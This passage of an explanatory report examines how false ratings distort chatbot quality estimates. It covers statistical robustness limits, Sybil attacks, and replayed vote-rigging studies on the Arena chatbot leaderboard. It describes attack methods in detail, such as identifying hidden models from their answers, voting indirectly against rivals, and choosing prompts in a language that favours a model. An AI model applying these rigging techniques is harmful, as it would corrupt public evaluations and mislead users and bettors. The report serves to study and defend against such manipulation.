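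The assumption of fixed models matters a lot in practice. In the two-site example, where the true treatment effect was 0.5, the estimate turned negative after two added records when the models were held fixed. When Kim reran the whole analysis after each addition, refitting offset part of the attack, and the estimate stayed positive until the fourth record.

The same thing happens with the 25 false thumbs-up in the thin topic. If the operator weights ratings by last month's response rates, each rating there counts as 200 interactions, so the false ones add 5,000 imaginary good answers and raise the estimate to 73%. If the operator recalculates the response rates, the estimate is 70%.

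Kim also audited real data on 1,566 people, some of whom had quit smoking. The original analysis found that quitting led to a weight gain of 3.40 kg, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding the worst 16 records, 1% of the sample, lowered this estimate by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors either way. Adding 5% reduced the estimated gain to almost zero.

In a simulated network of eight sites, strict limits on each contributor and site cut the worst-case movement by 60% when the models stayed fixed, but by only 9% after refitting. Kim also derived a guaranteed upper bound on the movement after refitting. The bound held in all 750 tests, but it was typically at least 10,000 times larger than the actual movement, so it's no use for prediction.

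A simple version of the audit works for the coding and writing example, where the corrected estimate was 60%. The catalogue contains only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for each topic. Pushing the estimate below 50% takes at least 72 false thumbs-down, all in writing. Raising it to 70% takes at least 500 false thumbs-up, 400 in coding and 100 in writing. A rival would therefore need about a seventh as many false ratings to lower the score by ten points as the chatbot's owner would need to raise it by ten. The operator could have calculated this before any attack.

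An operator can't detect this vulnerability from the standard error. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) reports a search for the few records whose removal would most change published results in economics. Removing less than 1% of the data reversed several conclusions. In one study of small loans in Mexico, removing a single observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. This can happen even when the model is correct and the sample is large, if the effect is small compared with the noise in the data. The paper's examples include a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, so shrinkage doesn't fully prevent the problem. Some other results held up after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

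### Why "doubly robust" doesn't mean robust to attack

Kim's audit targets the doubly robust estimator, whose name suggests more protection than it gives. For ratings, let g be the quality that its quality model predicts for an answer, and s the chance of a rating that its response model predicts. Every interaction contributes g. Each rated interaction also contributes

(rating − g) / s

where a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The estimate is the total divided by the number of interactions.

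If the quality model is right, the differences between honest ratings and predictions average out to zero, so errors in s don't bias the estimate. If the response model is right instead, the weighted differences add up to the quality model's error and cancel it.

Now put a false thumbs-up in the thin topic, where g is 0.6 and s is 0.005. It contributes an extra (1 − 0.6) / 0.005 = 80, and dividing by 10,000 interactions gives 0.8 points. That is the leverage formula again, apart from a small difference due to the added rating. Both models were exactly right before the click, and the click did the same damage as it does to plain post-stratification. The guarantee depends on the ratings being honest given the topic, so that the differences behave as the models predict. An attacker chooses ratings that break this. (Multilevel regression and post-stratification can't claim even the ordinary guarantee,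 as nobody has shown it to be doubly robust, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026).)

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, found a similar weakness in a different setting. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. They made small changes to existing records instead of adding new ones. Changing 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in a simulated HIV treatment problem. The weighted doubly robust method was among the least resistant of the five they attacked.

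Statisticians can add protection against contamination separately. *Penalized Empirical Likelihood for Doubly Robust Causal Inference under Contamination* (2025) proposes an estimator that limits the influence of extreme outcomes on the quality model. *SHIFT* (2026) found that its standard doubly robust baseline got worse under contamination, and suggests capping how much any record can contribute. The first idea seems of little use for thumbs data, because a false thumbs-up looks the same as a true one and there is no extreme outcome to limit. The weight is extreme, at 200 in the thin topic, so capping weights is more promising.

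## What theory says any estimator can withstand

Capping weights limits how much bad data can damage one kind of estimator. Statisticians have also proved limits that hold for every estimator, and these limits depend heavily on whether the data are missing true values or contain false ones.

### Hiding values and inventing them

*Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) defines two models of contaminated data. In both, a share 1 − ε of the records is clean, meaning that every true value has the same chance q of being visible. The remaining share ε is contaminated. In the *arbitrary contamination* model, the contaminated records can contain any values. In the *realisable contamination* model, they are true values from the same population, but the chance of seeing each one may depend on the value in any way.

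For a single measurement, realisable contamination means that the chance a value is visible always lies between q(1 − ε) and q(1 − ε) + ε. Ma and colleagues give the example of an income survey in which people with low or high incomes answered less often. Response rates stayed between 60% and 85% at every income level, which corresponds to q = 0.8 and ε = 0.25.

Their examples come from surveys, medicine and air-quality data, but the models also suit ratings. When honest users rate unevenly, some values are missing, as when a developer's code runs and the developer leaves no rating. A false thumbs-down adds a value that doesn't belong in the data. Manipulation can do either. A company that shows its feedback buttons only after conversations that went well is hiding values. A rival who asks a chatbot only the puzzles it fails is adding values that don't belong, even though every click is accurate,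 because those conversations aren't drawn from real use.

### Where estimates break down

Suppose every value is visible and half the data are false. The genuine measurements cluster around 10, and an attacker has built an identical cluster around 1,000. An analyst can't tell which cluster is genuine, and the attacker could have put the false one anywhere, so the worst-case error of any method is unlimited.

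Missing honest values reduce the share of false records that an estimator can withstand. Ma and colleagues prove that under arbitrary contamination the worst-case error becomes unlimited once ε, the share of records that are false, reaches q / (1 + q), where q is the share of honest values that are observed. This threshold is one half only if nothing is missing. At the threshold, there are as many false values as visible honest ones. For a chatbot with a 15% response rate, the threshold is 13% of all records. Out of 10,000 records, 1,304 would be false ratings, and the other 8,696 would produce about 1,304 honest ratings. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues found among Google developers, 60 false ratings in 10,000 records would be enough.

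Realisable contamination does much less damage if the true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Ma and colleagues show that consistent estimation (error that shrinks to zero as data accumulate) is then possible even if the contaminated share approaches 100%, as long as it does so slowly. One estimator that achieves this is the midpoint between the largest and smallest visible values.

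This estimator uses only the two most extreme values. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) explains why the extremes are so useful. With response rates between 60% and 85%, hiding can distort the relative frequency of two values by a factor of at most 1.42. Two bell curves whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation have almost equal heights near the middle, so hiding could make either look like the other there. But beyond about 3.5 standard deviations, one curve is more than 1.42 times as high as the other, and the ratio keeps growing. Hiding can't produce a ratio that large, so the tails show which mean is right.

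But only about one value in 5,000 lies that far out. To detect a shift half as large, the analyst would need values about 7 standard deviations out, which occur roughly once in 700 billion. No estimator can avoid this slow improvement. Ma and colleagues prove that with a constant share of contamination, the error can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the logarithm of the sample size.

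Estimating many averages at once adds a computational problem. For d averages and a total error of ρ standard deviations, Verchand and colleagues show that roughly d × e^(1/ρ²) observations are enough in principle, but that several standard families of fast algorithms need about d^(1/ρ²). With 100 averages and an error of half a standard deviation, these formulas give about 5,500 and 100 million observations, ignoring constants. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) reports a similar gap and gives an algorithm that nearly achieves the best tradeoff. A fast algorithm of some other type might still need fewer observations. Verchand and colleagues also found that the gap largely disappears in linear regression.

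### Yes/no ratings have no tails

Almost none of these positive results apply to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Ma and colleagues prove that consistent estimation under realisable contamination is impossible if the analyst knows only that extreme values are rare, not that the distribution is normal. A thumbs rating has only two possible values, so there are no tails to examine.

Suppose that every user has between a 60% and 85% chance of leaving a rating, that 70% of users respond overall, and that half of the ratings are positive. The true share of good answers could then be anywhere from about 42% to 58%, and a million more ratings would not narrow this range. This is the same problem as the unknown complaint ratio, but with a minimum and maximum response probability in place of a prior. The distribution of star ratings has a little more shape than a split between positive and negative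 ratings, but it stops at one and five, so it also lacks the tails that the normal result requires.

Invented ratings widen the range further. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has only two possible values, so the error is limited, but it can still cover most of the scale. If 60% of all ratings are positive and at most a share c of all ratings are false, the positive share among honest ratings lies between (0.6 − c) / (1 − c) and 0.6 / (1 − c), up to a maximum of 100%.

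| Largest possible share of false ratings | Lowest honest positive share | Highest honest positive share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 58% | 63% |
| 10% | 56% | 67% |
| 25% | 47% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 100% |

These ranges don't yet account for selection bias. In the coding topic, with 240 thumbs-up and 960 thumbs-down, a complaint ratio between 1 and 4 put quality between 20% and 50%. If up to a quarter of the ratings could also be false, the range widens to 0% to 59%.

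The 5% row is less reassuring than it looks, because a cap on the overall share of false ratings doesn't cap their share within a topic. In the earlier thin-topic example, 25 false thumbs-up made up under 5% of all ratings but half of the ratings in that topic, which is the breakdown point. The correction gave that topic half the weight in the final estimate.

### When the operator doesn't know how many are false

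All of these ranges assume that the operator knows a cap on the contamination share. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, studied yes/no data when the analyst doesn't know that share. Suppose 10% of ratings are thumbs-down. Perhaps a tenth of honest users were dissatisfied, or perhaps none were and a tenth of the ratings are false. Both produce the same data, so an operator who can't exclude either must report an interval at least 10 points wide, however many ratings there are.

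This penalty applies even if every rating is honest, because the interval has to allow for contamination that might have occurred. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* found a related penalty for normal data, where an analyst who doesn't know the contamination share needs an exponentially wider interval than one who does. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) attributes that penalty to the same need to allow for possible contamination. The penalty for yes/no data is smaller near the ends of the scale. For example, if there are no thumbs-down and the operator knows that fewer than half of the ratings are false, honest users must be almost entirely satisfied.

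The distribution of the data matters here too, as *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) showed for fully observed data. Not knowing the contamination share widens the confidence interval much more than it worsens the estimate. Ma and colleagues show that an estimator can adapt to an unknown share with little loss of accuracy. An operator might therefore have nearly the best possible estimate and still be unable to tell how accurate it is.

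Missing ratings cause the same difficulty without any fraud. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, assume that the analyst doesn't know how far response depends on the value. For data on a bounded scale, they prove that the width of the shortest valid interval approaches the missing share multiplied by the length of the scale. The chatbot with 500 thumbs-up, 1,000 thumbs-down and 8,500 silent interactions would get an interval from about 5%, if every silent user was dissatisfied, to about 90%, if all of them were satisfied. The interval is just as wide when the ratings are missing completely at random, because the operator can't know that they are.

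Several ratings from each person would help. Cho and colleagues also analyse data in which each record is a count of successes in m tries, and for such data the interval can shrink as m grows. With 50 ratings per account, honest accounts cluster around a typical number of thumbs-up, so an account with none stands out. This assumes that all honest accounts have the same chance of giving a thumbs-up, but real users differ.

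### One person, any number of accounts

The assumption that false ratings make up a fixed share of the total is itself generous. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft described the Sybil attack, arguing that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can almost always pose as many separate parties. *Dependable Filtering*, a paper on recommender systems, points out that researchers usually measure robustness by the proportion of malicious users, which assumes that attackers can't create identities at will.

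If attackers can create accounts freely, the percentages in the table above have little meaning. When an item has 1,500 honest ratings, 1,500 new accounts submitting one rating each raise the false share to half, and 13,500 raise it to 90%. Limiting each account to one rating only determines how many accounts the attacker needs. An operator who assumes that at most 10% of ratings are false is therefore making an assumption about how much it costs to create an account that passes the platform's checks. A guarantee that a score can withstand a certain number of forged votes depends on the same assumption.

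Some defences use social ties to detect fake accounts, assuming that a fake account has trouble befriending real people. Schonebeck, Snook and Yu report in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that common methods of this type miss a simple class of attacks already seen on real systems. These methods also need a social network, which a chatbot's feedback button usually lacks.

### Checking predictions against an honest user

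Stronger guarantees are possible when the system has some honest information that the attacker doesn't control. One source is the user who receives the recommendations. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied systems that predict what a person will like from the ratings of other people. They proved that for one class of algorithms

distortion ≤ (1 / n) × ln(1 / (1 − r))

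where n is the number of products this person has already rated and r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators. Distortion measures how far the manipulated data move the predictions, averaged over those n products.

When the algorithms in this class, called linear, learn from mixed data, the resulting model is a weighted average of the models they would learn from the honest data and the false data separately. The false model loses weight as a user rates more products, because it keeps predicting badly. With 10% of the data false, a system that would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time is still correct at least 75% of the time once users have rated 21 products. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know every honest rating.

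The bound also grows slowly as fake accounts multiply. Keeping the same five-point limit takes 139 ratings from the user if half the data are false, 461 if 90% are, and 922 if 99% are. That is a lot of ratings, but a plain average would do far worse.

But the guarantee is an average over products, and Yan and Van Roy say that it doesn't protect any particular one. With 10% of the data false, the bound allows a single prediction to move by up to 23 points, no matter how many products the user has rated. A shift that large would benefit a seller with one product to promote. The bound also measures distance from what the algorithm would have predicted from honest data alone, so any selection bias in the honest data remains.

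The distortion also depends on the algorithm. Nearest-neighbour systems predict from the people whose past ratings are most similar. Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which manipulators supply half the data by copying each honest profile and filling its blanks with the opposite of the honest opinion. The copies match honest users as well as the originals do, so they stay among the neighbours, and the distortion never falls as the user's history grows. In a test on Netflix ratings with fake profiles added, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the theoretical bound, while that of a linear algorithm and a nearly linear one stayed under it.

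### Making accounts earn their influence

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a way to limit how much each account can harm predictions. Their influence limiter, introduced in 2007, tracks the predictions made for one target user. Whenever another account rates an item, the system records how much that rating changed the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the system can tell whether the change made the prediction better or worse. The harm an account can do with its next rating never exceeds the total help it has given so far plus a small starting allowance.

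Each new account starts with an allowance of c / n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will tolerate. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, the allowance is 0.001, and an attacker with 1,000 accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage, whatever sequence of ratings the accounts leave. The limiter requires no assumption about what share of raters are honest.

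The drawback is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' ratings until they have built a record. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n / c), so preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles this bound. They also prove that any method with the same robustness must lose about this much in the worst case, because an account that guesses at random can look like an informed one for a long time. No recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of accounts and still be useful, since it would have to discard everything that honest raters contributed.

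The guarantee covers only net damage, so an account can rate many unimportant items honestly and then use the influence it gains to distort the rating of the one item its owner cares about. The limiter also measures only the immediate effect of a rating, so it doesn't capture the damage from ratings that mislead the system about later items. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat for recommenders because attackers can often work out how the algorithm will respond.

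Thumbs data lack most of what these two methods need. A chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, so there is no second user's rating to show whether the first was fair. Judges who label an anchor set could provide that check, but only for the answers they label. Users' rating histories are also very short. The developers in the Google study averaged roughly half a rating each, so an influence limiter would have ignored nearly all of their ratings.

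### Learning while fake users arrive

Rankings that a platform keeps updating offer another kind of protection. Golrezaei, Manshadi and Schneider (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, study a shop that learns from customers' behavior how to rank its products, while sellers hire fake customers that the shop can't distinguish from real ones. They show that algorithms that are optimal without fake customers can settle on very poor rankings when fake customers are present. They also give algorithms that converge efficiently to good rankings, whether or not the shop knows the number of fake customers.

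This guarantee is probably compatible with the result that an unknown share of false yes/no ratings leaves a permanent gap, because it concerns a fixed number of fake users rather than a constant share of the traffic. A thousand fake customers matter less as real ones keep arriving, so the shop can recover by continuing to learn. If a seller instead hired fake customers in proportion to the shop's growth, the false share would never fall, and more data alone would not separate the fake preferences from the real ones.

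## Replaying false votes on chatbot leaderboards

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), the best-known public ranking of chatbots, has the same problem as the shop with fake customers. It updates its ranking continuously from public votes, and a false vote looks the same in its records as an honest one. Arena has released large logs of real votes, so researchers can add simulated false votes to a copy of a log and measure how the ranking would have changed.

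### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models side by side. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the visitor can then vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena converts these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores. On Arena's scale, which comes from chess ratings,

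chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. With those scores, the formula predicts as many wins for each model, against the opponents it met, as the model actually had.

Every vote counts equally in this calculation, so the scores depend on which prompts visitors bring and which visitors vote.

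A high rank on a chatbot leaderboard is worth money. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Outsiders can also profit by betting on the rankings. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by the bot-detection vendor Castle, describes a Polymarket bet on which company's model will lead Arena's text ranking on December 31, 2026.

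### How a replay works

The researchers fit scores to a log of real votes and choose a target model to promote. They then simulate an attacker who visits the site repeatedly. On each visit, the program draws two models, and the attacker votes by a fixed rule or leaves without voting. They refit the scores as the false votes accumulate and count how many the target needs to reach a given rank. None of the false votes go to the live site.

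For most of these rules the attacker has to know which model wrote which answer. Arena hides the names to prevent this, but a model can often be identified from its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could tell whether a target model had written an answer with over 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, took on the harder task of picking the right model out of 25 and succeeded about 79% of the time. They also collected 360 answers from three models through Arena itself and identified the model correctly for 328 of them.

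Newer models are no harder to identify from their answers. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) gave their detector two answers to the same prompt, one of them from the target model. On prompts from Arena, it picked the target's answer 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and every time for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The attacker doesn't need to be this accurate. In Huang and colleagues' replay, lifting the lowest-ranked model by 50 places took 1,246 votes with perfect identification and 1,383 with 90% accuracy.

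### Voting for one model

Huang and colleagues used a log of 1,670,250 votes by 477,322 users. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to be one of the two shown and otherwise left without voting. They assumed the attacker identified the target with 95% accuracy.

| Target model | Move | Honest votes on the model | False votes | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
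| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

They conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Most of their results fit this, but lifting GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took 3,125.

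The 3,127 false votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the top would be under 0.2% of all votes in the log. The average user cast 3.5 votes, so about 900 average users would cast as many.

The attacker needs many more conversations than votes, because they can't choose which models appear. With 129 models and two per conversation, the target appears in about one conversation in 65. To cast the 3,127 votes, the attacker would have to start 206,000 conversations and abandon almost all of them.

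Low-ranked models are easier to move on the leaderboard, partly because they have few votes. New models also have few votes, and Arena may show them more often at first to collect votes quickly. An attacker would therefore probably do best to start on release day, when the press is also paying the most attention.

### Votes on other models

An attacker who acts only when the target appears wastes most visits, but false votes in other contests can also help the target. An invented example shows how. Suppose models A, B and C have met 100 times in each pairing:

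| Pairing | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | B wins 52 to 48 |
| A against C | A wins 70 to 30 |
| B against C | B wins 70 to 30 |

B has 122 wins and A has 118, so B ranks first. Somebody who wants A on top then casts six false votes for C, a weak model, in contests between B and C. The Bradley–Terry scores now put A first, although no false vote involved A. The false votes lower B's score and raise C's, so A's easy wins over C count for more.

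Voting for A over B would have taken five false votes, so the indirect route takes hardly more. Voting for A over C would have taken fifteen, because the fit already gives A a high probability of beating C and a win there barely changes the scores.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to an old voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it. Adding up the points amounts to ranking candidates by how often voters prefer them to a rival, averaged over all the rivals. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model implicitly does the same. (When every pair of models meets equally often, its ranking is simply the order of total wins.)

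The order of two candidates in a Borda election therefore depends on how voters rank the other candidates. Supporters of A can hurt B by ranking C above B, even if they think B is better than C. Fleisig and colleagues note that voters in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections, have voted strategically in this way.

The dependence appears even without an attack. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from a real Arena log and found that the remaining models could move one to four ranks relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of this movement but not all.

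Min and colleagues measured how much the indirect votes add, using about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. In their simplest test, the attacker knew every model's identity. The target models started around 92nd place.

| Contests the attacker sees | Places gained, voting only for the target | Places gained, voting in every contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
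| 50,000 | 12 to 13 | 21 to 22 |

With 20,000 votes, the attack raised the target model five or six places even when the target never appeared in any contest. Min and colleagues say in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but their detailed comparison starts at 5,000 votes, which works out to about 1,000 votes per place.

These counts aren't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' vote counts because Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker sees as a vote. Their 5,000 therefore corresponds to conversations in the earlier table. That is still far fewer than the 24,000 conversations LLaMA 13B needed to gain four places when the attacker voted only for the target.

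An attacker can get much of the benefit by learning to recognize only a few rivals. In Cho and Kim's replay of about 140,000 contests, the attacker voted for the target when it appeared and against any of the three models ranked highest at the start. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first took 22,200 conversations instead of 45,800, and moving it to second took 2,000 instead of 16,800. The average reduction across four goals for o3 was 70%.

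The attacker cast more votes this way, 3,066 instead of 1,618 for the climb to first, because fewer conversations went to waste.

Better identification helped less, and Cho and Kim's detector cut the number of conversations by about 19% on average compared with earlier methods. It made almost no difference to o3's climb to first place, but it mattered more for Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place and needed 64,700 conversations to reach the top with their detector, or 109,100 with the crudest one.

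Fleisig and colleagues also tried voting in every contest, on a smaller log of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes, about 10% of the log, raised models by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. A simpler rule was to vote for the target when it was present and otherwise for the weaker model. It raised models by at most 15 places but lifted 15 models into the top five. The method that recalculated the scores before every vote needed more computation and lifted only eight into the top five.

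### Sincere votes on chosen prompts

The false votes described so far contradict or ignore the voter's real opinion. Fleisig and colleagues also simulated attackers who always vote for the answer they prefer but choose the prompts. If a model does unusually well in one language, for example, the attacker writes only in that language. The attacker doesn't need to identify any model, and every visit produces a useful vote.

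They found the language in which each target model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 contests in that language. Models gained up to 15 places, with Reka Core rising from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd on Croatian prompts. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks.

This is prevalence stuffing applied to a leaderboard. A platform could give each language a fixed weight, but each vote in a rarely used language would then have the most influence.

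The size of these gains is doubtful, however. The added contests were copies of real ones from the log, and a language needed only 20 recorded contests to qualify. A model can easily do well in 20 contests by luck. Copying those contests thousands of times repeats the same lucky results, whereas a real attacker who sent thousands of new Scots prompts would get new results. In Fleisig and colleagues' regression, gains were larger when the chosen language had fewer recorded contests, which fits this suspicion.

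But luck probably doesn't explain everything. The gains still reached 14 places when the test was repeated with groups based on whether prompts involved creativity, complexity, mathematics or specialist knowledge. These groups presumably contain many more contests than Scots does.

### Adding copies of a model

A company can also change the ranking by entering more models. Suppose it adds C, which usually loses to A and beats B. Voters who preferred A to B now rank A, C, B, which widens A's Borda lead over B by a point. Voters who preferred B to A now rank B, A, C, which leaves B's lead over A unchanged. Each further copy of C has the same effect.

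For each target model, Fleisig and colleagues searched for the model that would help it most and added up to ten copies of that model. Targets usually gained one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to fourth. Combining copies with chosen prompts produced the largest gain in any of these replays, 45 places in a ranking of 55 models, but only nine models gained more than ten places from the combination.

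Each copy also came with a duplicate of the original model's contests. The average model in this log took part in roughly 3,600, so ten copies would add about 36,000 contests to a log of 100,000. Honest visitors would cast those votes, so the attacker would not have to supply them, but the platform would have to accept ten near-identical entries and show them as often as any other model.

It is unclear whether LMArena would allow this. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, any provider can submit as many public and private variants as it likes while there is capacity, and the site publishes results only for publicly available models. One company could therefore enter many models. But the most useful model to copy may belong to a competitor, in which case the attacker would have to submit convincing imitations of it.

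### Attacking an adjusted ranking

Nearly all of these replays attack the plain Bradley–Terry ranking. Min and colleagues also tested the version that Arena adjusts for answer length, to separate a model's quality from the effect of length on voters. Their test is the closest these replays come to an attack on a corrected estimate, although the adjustment doesn't address selection bias.

This experiment used 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes, under more realistic conditions than the simplest test. The attacker saw only published scores, had to guess the models' identities and competed with other people's votes. Four target models under four versions of the attack gained 3.9 places on average in the plain ranking and 4.2 in the adjusted one.

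The average gain across all four models was similar in the two rankings, but the adjustment affected individual models differently. Vicuna 7B rose an average of 6.5 places in the plain ranking and 10.3 in the adjusted one, while the other three models rose an average of 3.1 and 2.2. The adjustment reduced the average gain for two of those three and left it the same for the third. Post-stratification is similarly uneven, protecting topics with many ratings and exposing those with few. Min and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit the adjustment by choosing prompts that produce answers of similar length, because the false votes would then count for more.

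### From a replay to the live site

Each replay treats the recorded votes as honest. If some were already false, the starting ranking is wrong too, and nobody can tell from the log by how much.

The logs are also smaller than Arena's live text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, about three times as many as the largest log here and 50 times as many as Fleisig and colleagues'. They tested the effect of size by shrinking their log to a quarter and resampling it to double its length. The same percentage of false votes produced nearly the same gain each time, so the number of false votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the log. This agrees with the theory that a constant share of false ratings causes an error that more data doesn't remove.

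If the pattern holds at 5 million votes, a shift of two or three places, which took under 2,000 false votes in the test, would take up to 100,000. But the largest log tested had about 200,000 votes, so this is a long extrapolation. Arena's separate rankings for code and search have around 100,000 votes, and Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply more directly there.

In one of Min and colleagues' tests, 100,000 honest votes from other users during an attack reduced a gain of about ten places by only about one. In a replay, however, neither the visitors nor the platform change their behavior in response to the attack. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, but Arena already had bot detection and other defences at the time. Cho and Kim say that their counts are evidence of relative risk, not of what a real attack would cost.

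Ranks can also make a small error look large. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work by researchers at MIT and IBM, who found that removing 0.003% of the votes could move the top model out of first place. They chose which votes to remove, much as Broderick and colleagues did with economic data. A lead that depends on three votes in every 100,000 is close to a tie, so losing it is weak evidence about the model's quality. Fleisig and colleagues similarly found that false votes moved a model furthest in the ranking when many rivals had scores just above its own. The shift in a model's score matters more than a jump of 20 places to someone who wants to know how good the model is, though the places may matter more to the company that makes it.

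An attacker betting on Arena may not need the false rank to last either, because the votes would have to survive only until the market settles. Castle describes a similar case in which a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth, but the prediction market Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart. There is no public proof that bettors were behind the streams.

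No public evidence confirms that anyone has successfully rigged Arena. Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper included a statement from Chatbot Arena that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have won money on prediction markets by voting with a script. The platform replied that it filters out such votes, and nobody seems to have verified either account. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because outsiders can't see which accounts cast which votes, and even the platform would have difficulty recognizing sincere votes on chosen prompts.

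## Simulated attacks on systems that adjust for who is rating

Arena gives every vote the same weight. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, corrects each note's score for the kinds of people who chose to rate it, so attacks on the system show how a corrected estimate behaves when some ratings are false.

Contributors rate one another's notes as "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which X counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. People choose which notes to rate, so a plain average would depend heavily on which political camp rated the note. X instead uses bridging, which scores a note by the agreement among raters who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues introduced the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), titled after the system's original name. Meta now uses the same core model.

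### How the model separates quality from viewpoint

The model predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A viewpoint is a single number, mostly between −1 and 1, that the model infers from patterns of agreement. Raters don't declare a political side, and the signs are arbitrary, but the number typically tracks political orientation. When a rater and a note have viewpoints of the same sign, the last term is positive, which raises the predicted rating whatever the note's quality. The quality term is the support that remains after this adjustment, roughly what a neutral rater would give. As a basic rule, X shows a note only if its quality exceeds 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

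The fitting software chooses the numbers that best reproduce the recorded ratings, with a penalty on large values. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. So when either quality or viewpoint could explain one-sided support, the model attributes much of it to viewpoint.

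For a single note, this amounts to fitting a line through a scatter of points, one per rating. The horizontal axis is the rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis is the rating minus the overall mean and the rater's leniency. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality.

The table below applies the published formula to invented ratings, assuming that every rater has average leniency and that notes receive an average of 100 ratings.

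| Ratings on the note | Quality score |
| --- | --- |
| 50 Helpful from viewpoint −0.5, 50 Helpful from +0.5 | 0.57 |
| 50 Helpful from −0.5, 50 Not Helpful from +0.5 | 0.14 |
| 100 Helpful from −0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 Helpful from −0.5 | 0.29 |
| 100 Helpful from −0.5, 5 Helpful from +0.4 | 0.41 |

A thousand unanimous supporters from one camp leave the note well short of 0.40, but adding five supporters from the other camp to the original hundred raises it above that threshold. Those five ratings have high leverage because, like a click in a thinly rated topic, they are almost the only evidence about one part of the population.

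### Accounts that look like opponents

In the chatbot example, a rating's topic came from the user's prompt, but Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint from their earlier ratings, which they control. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could be exploited, entirely in simulation, using X's public code and data. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

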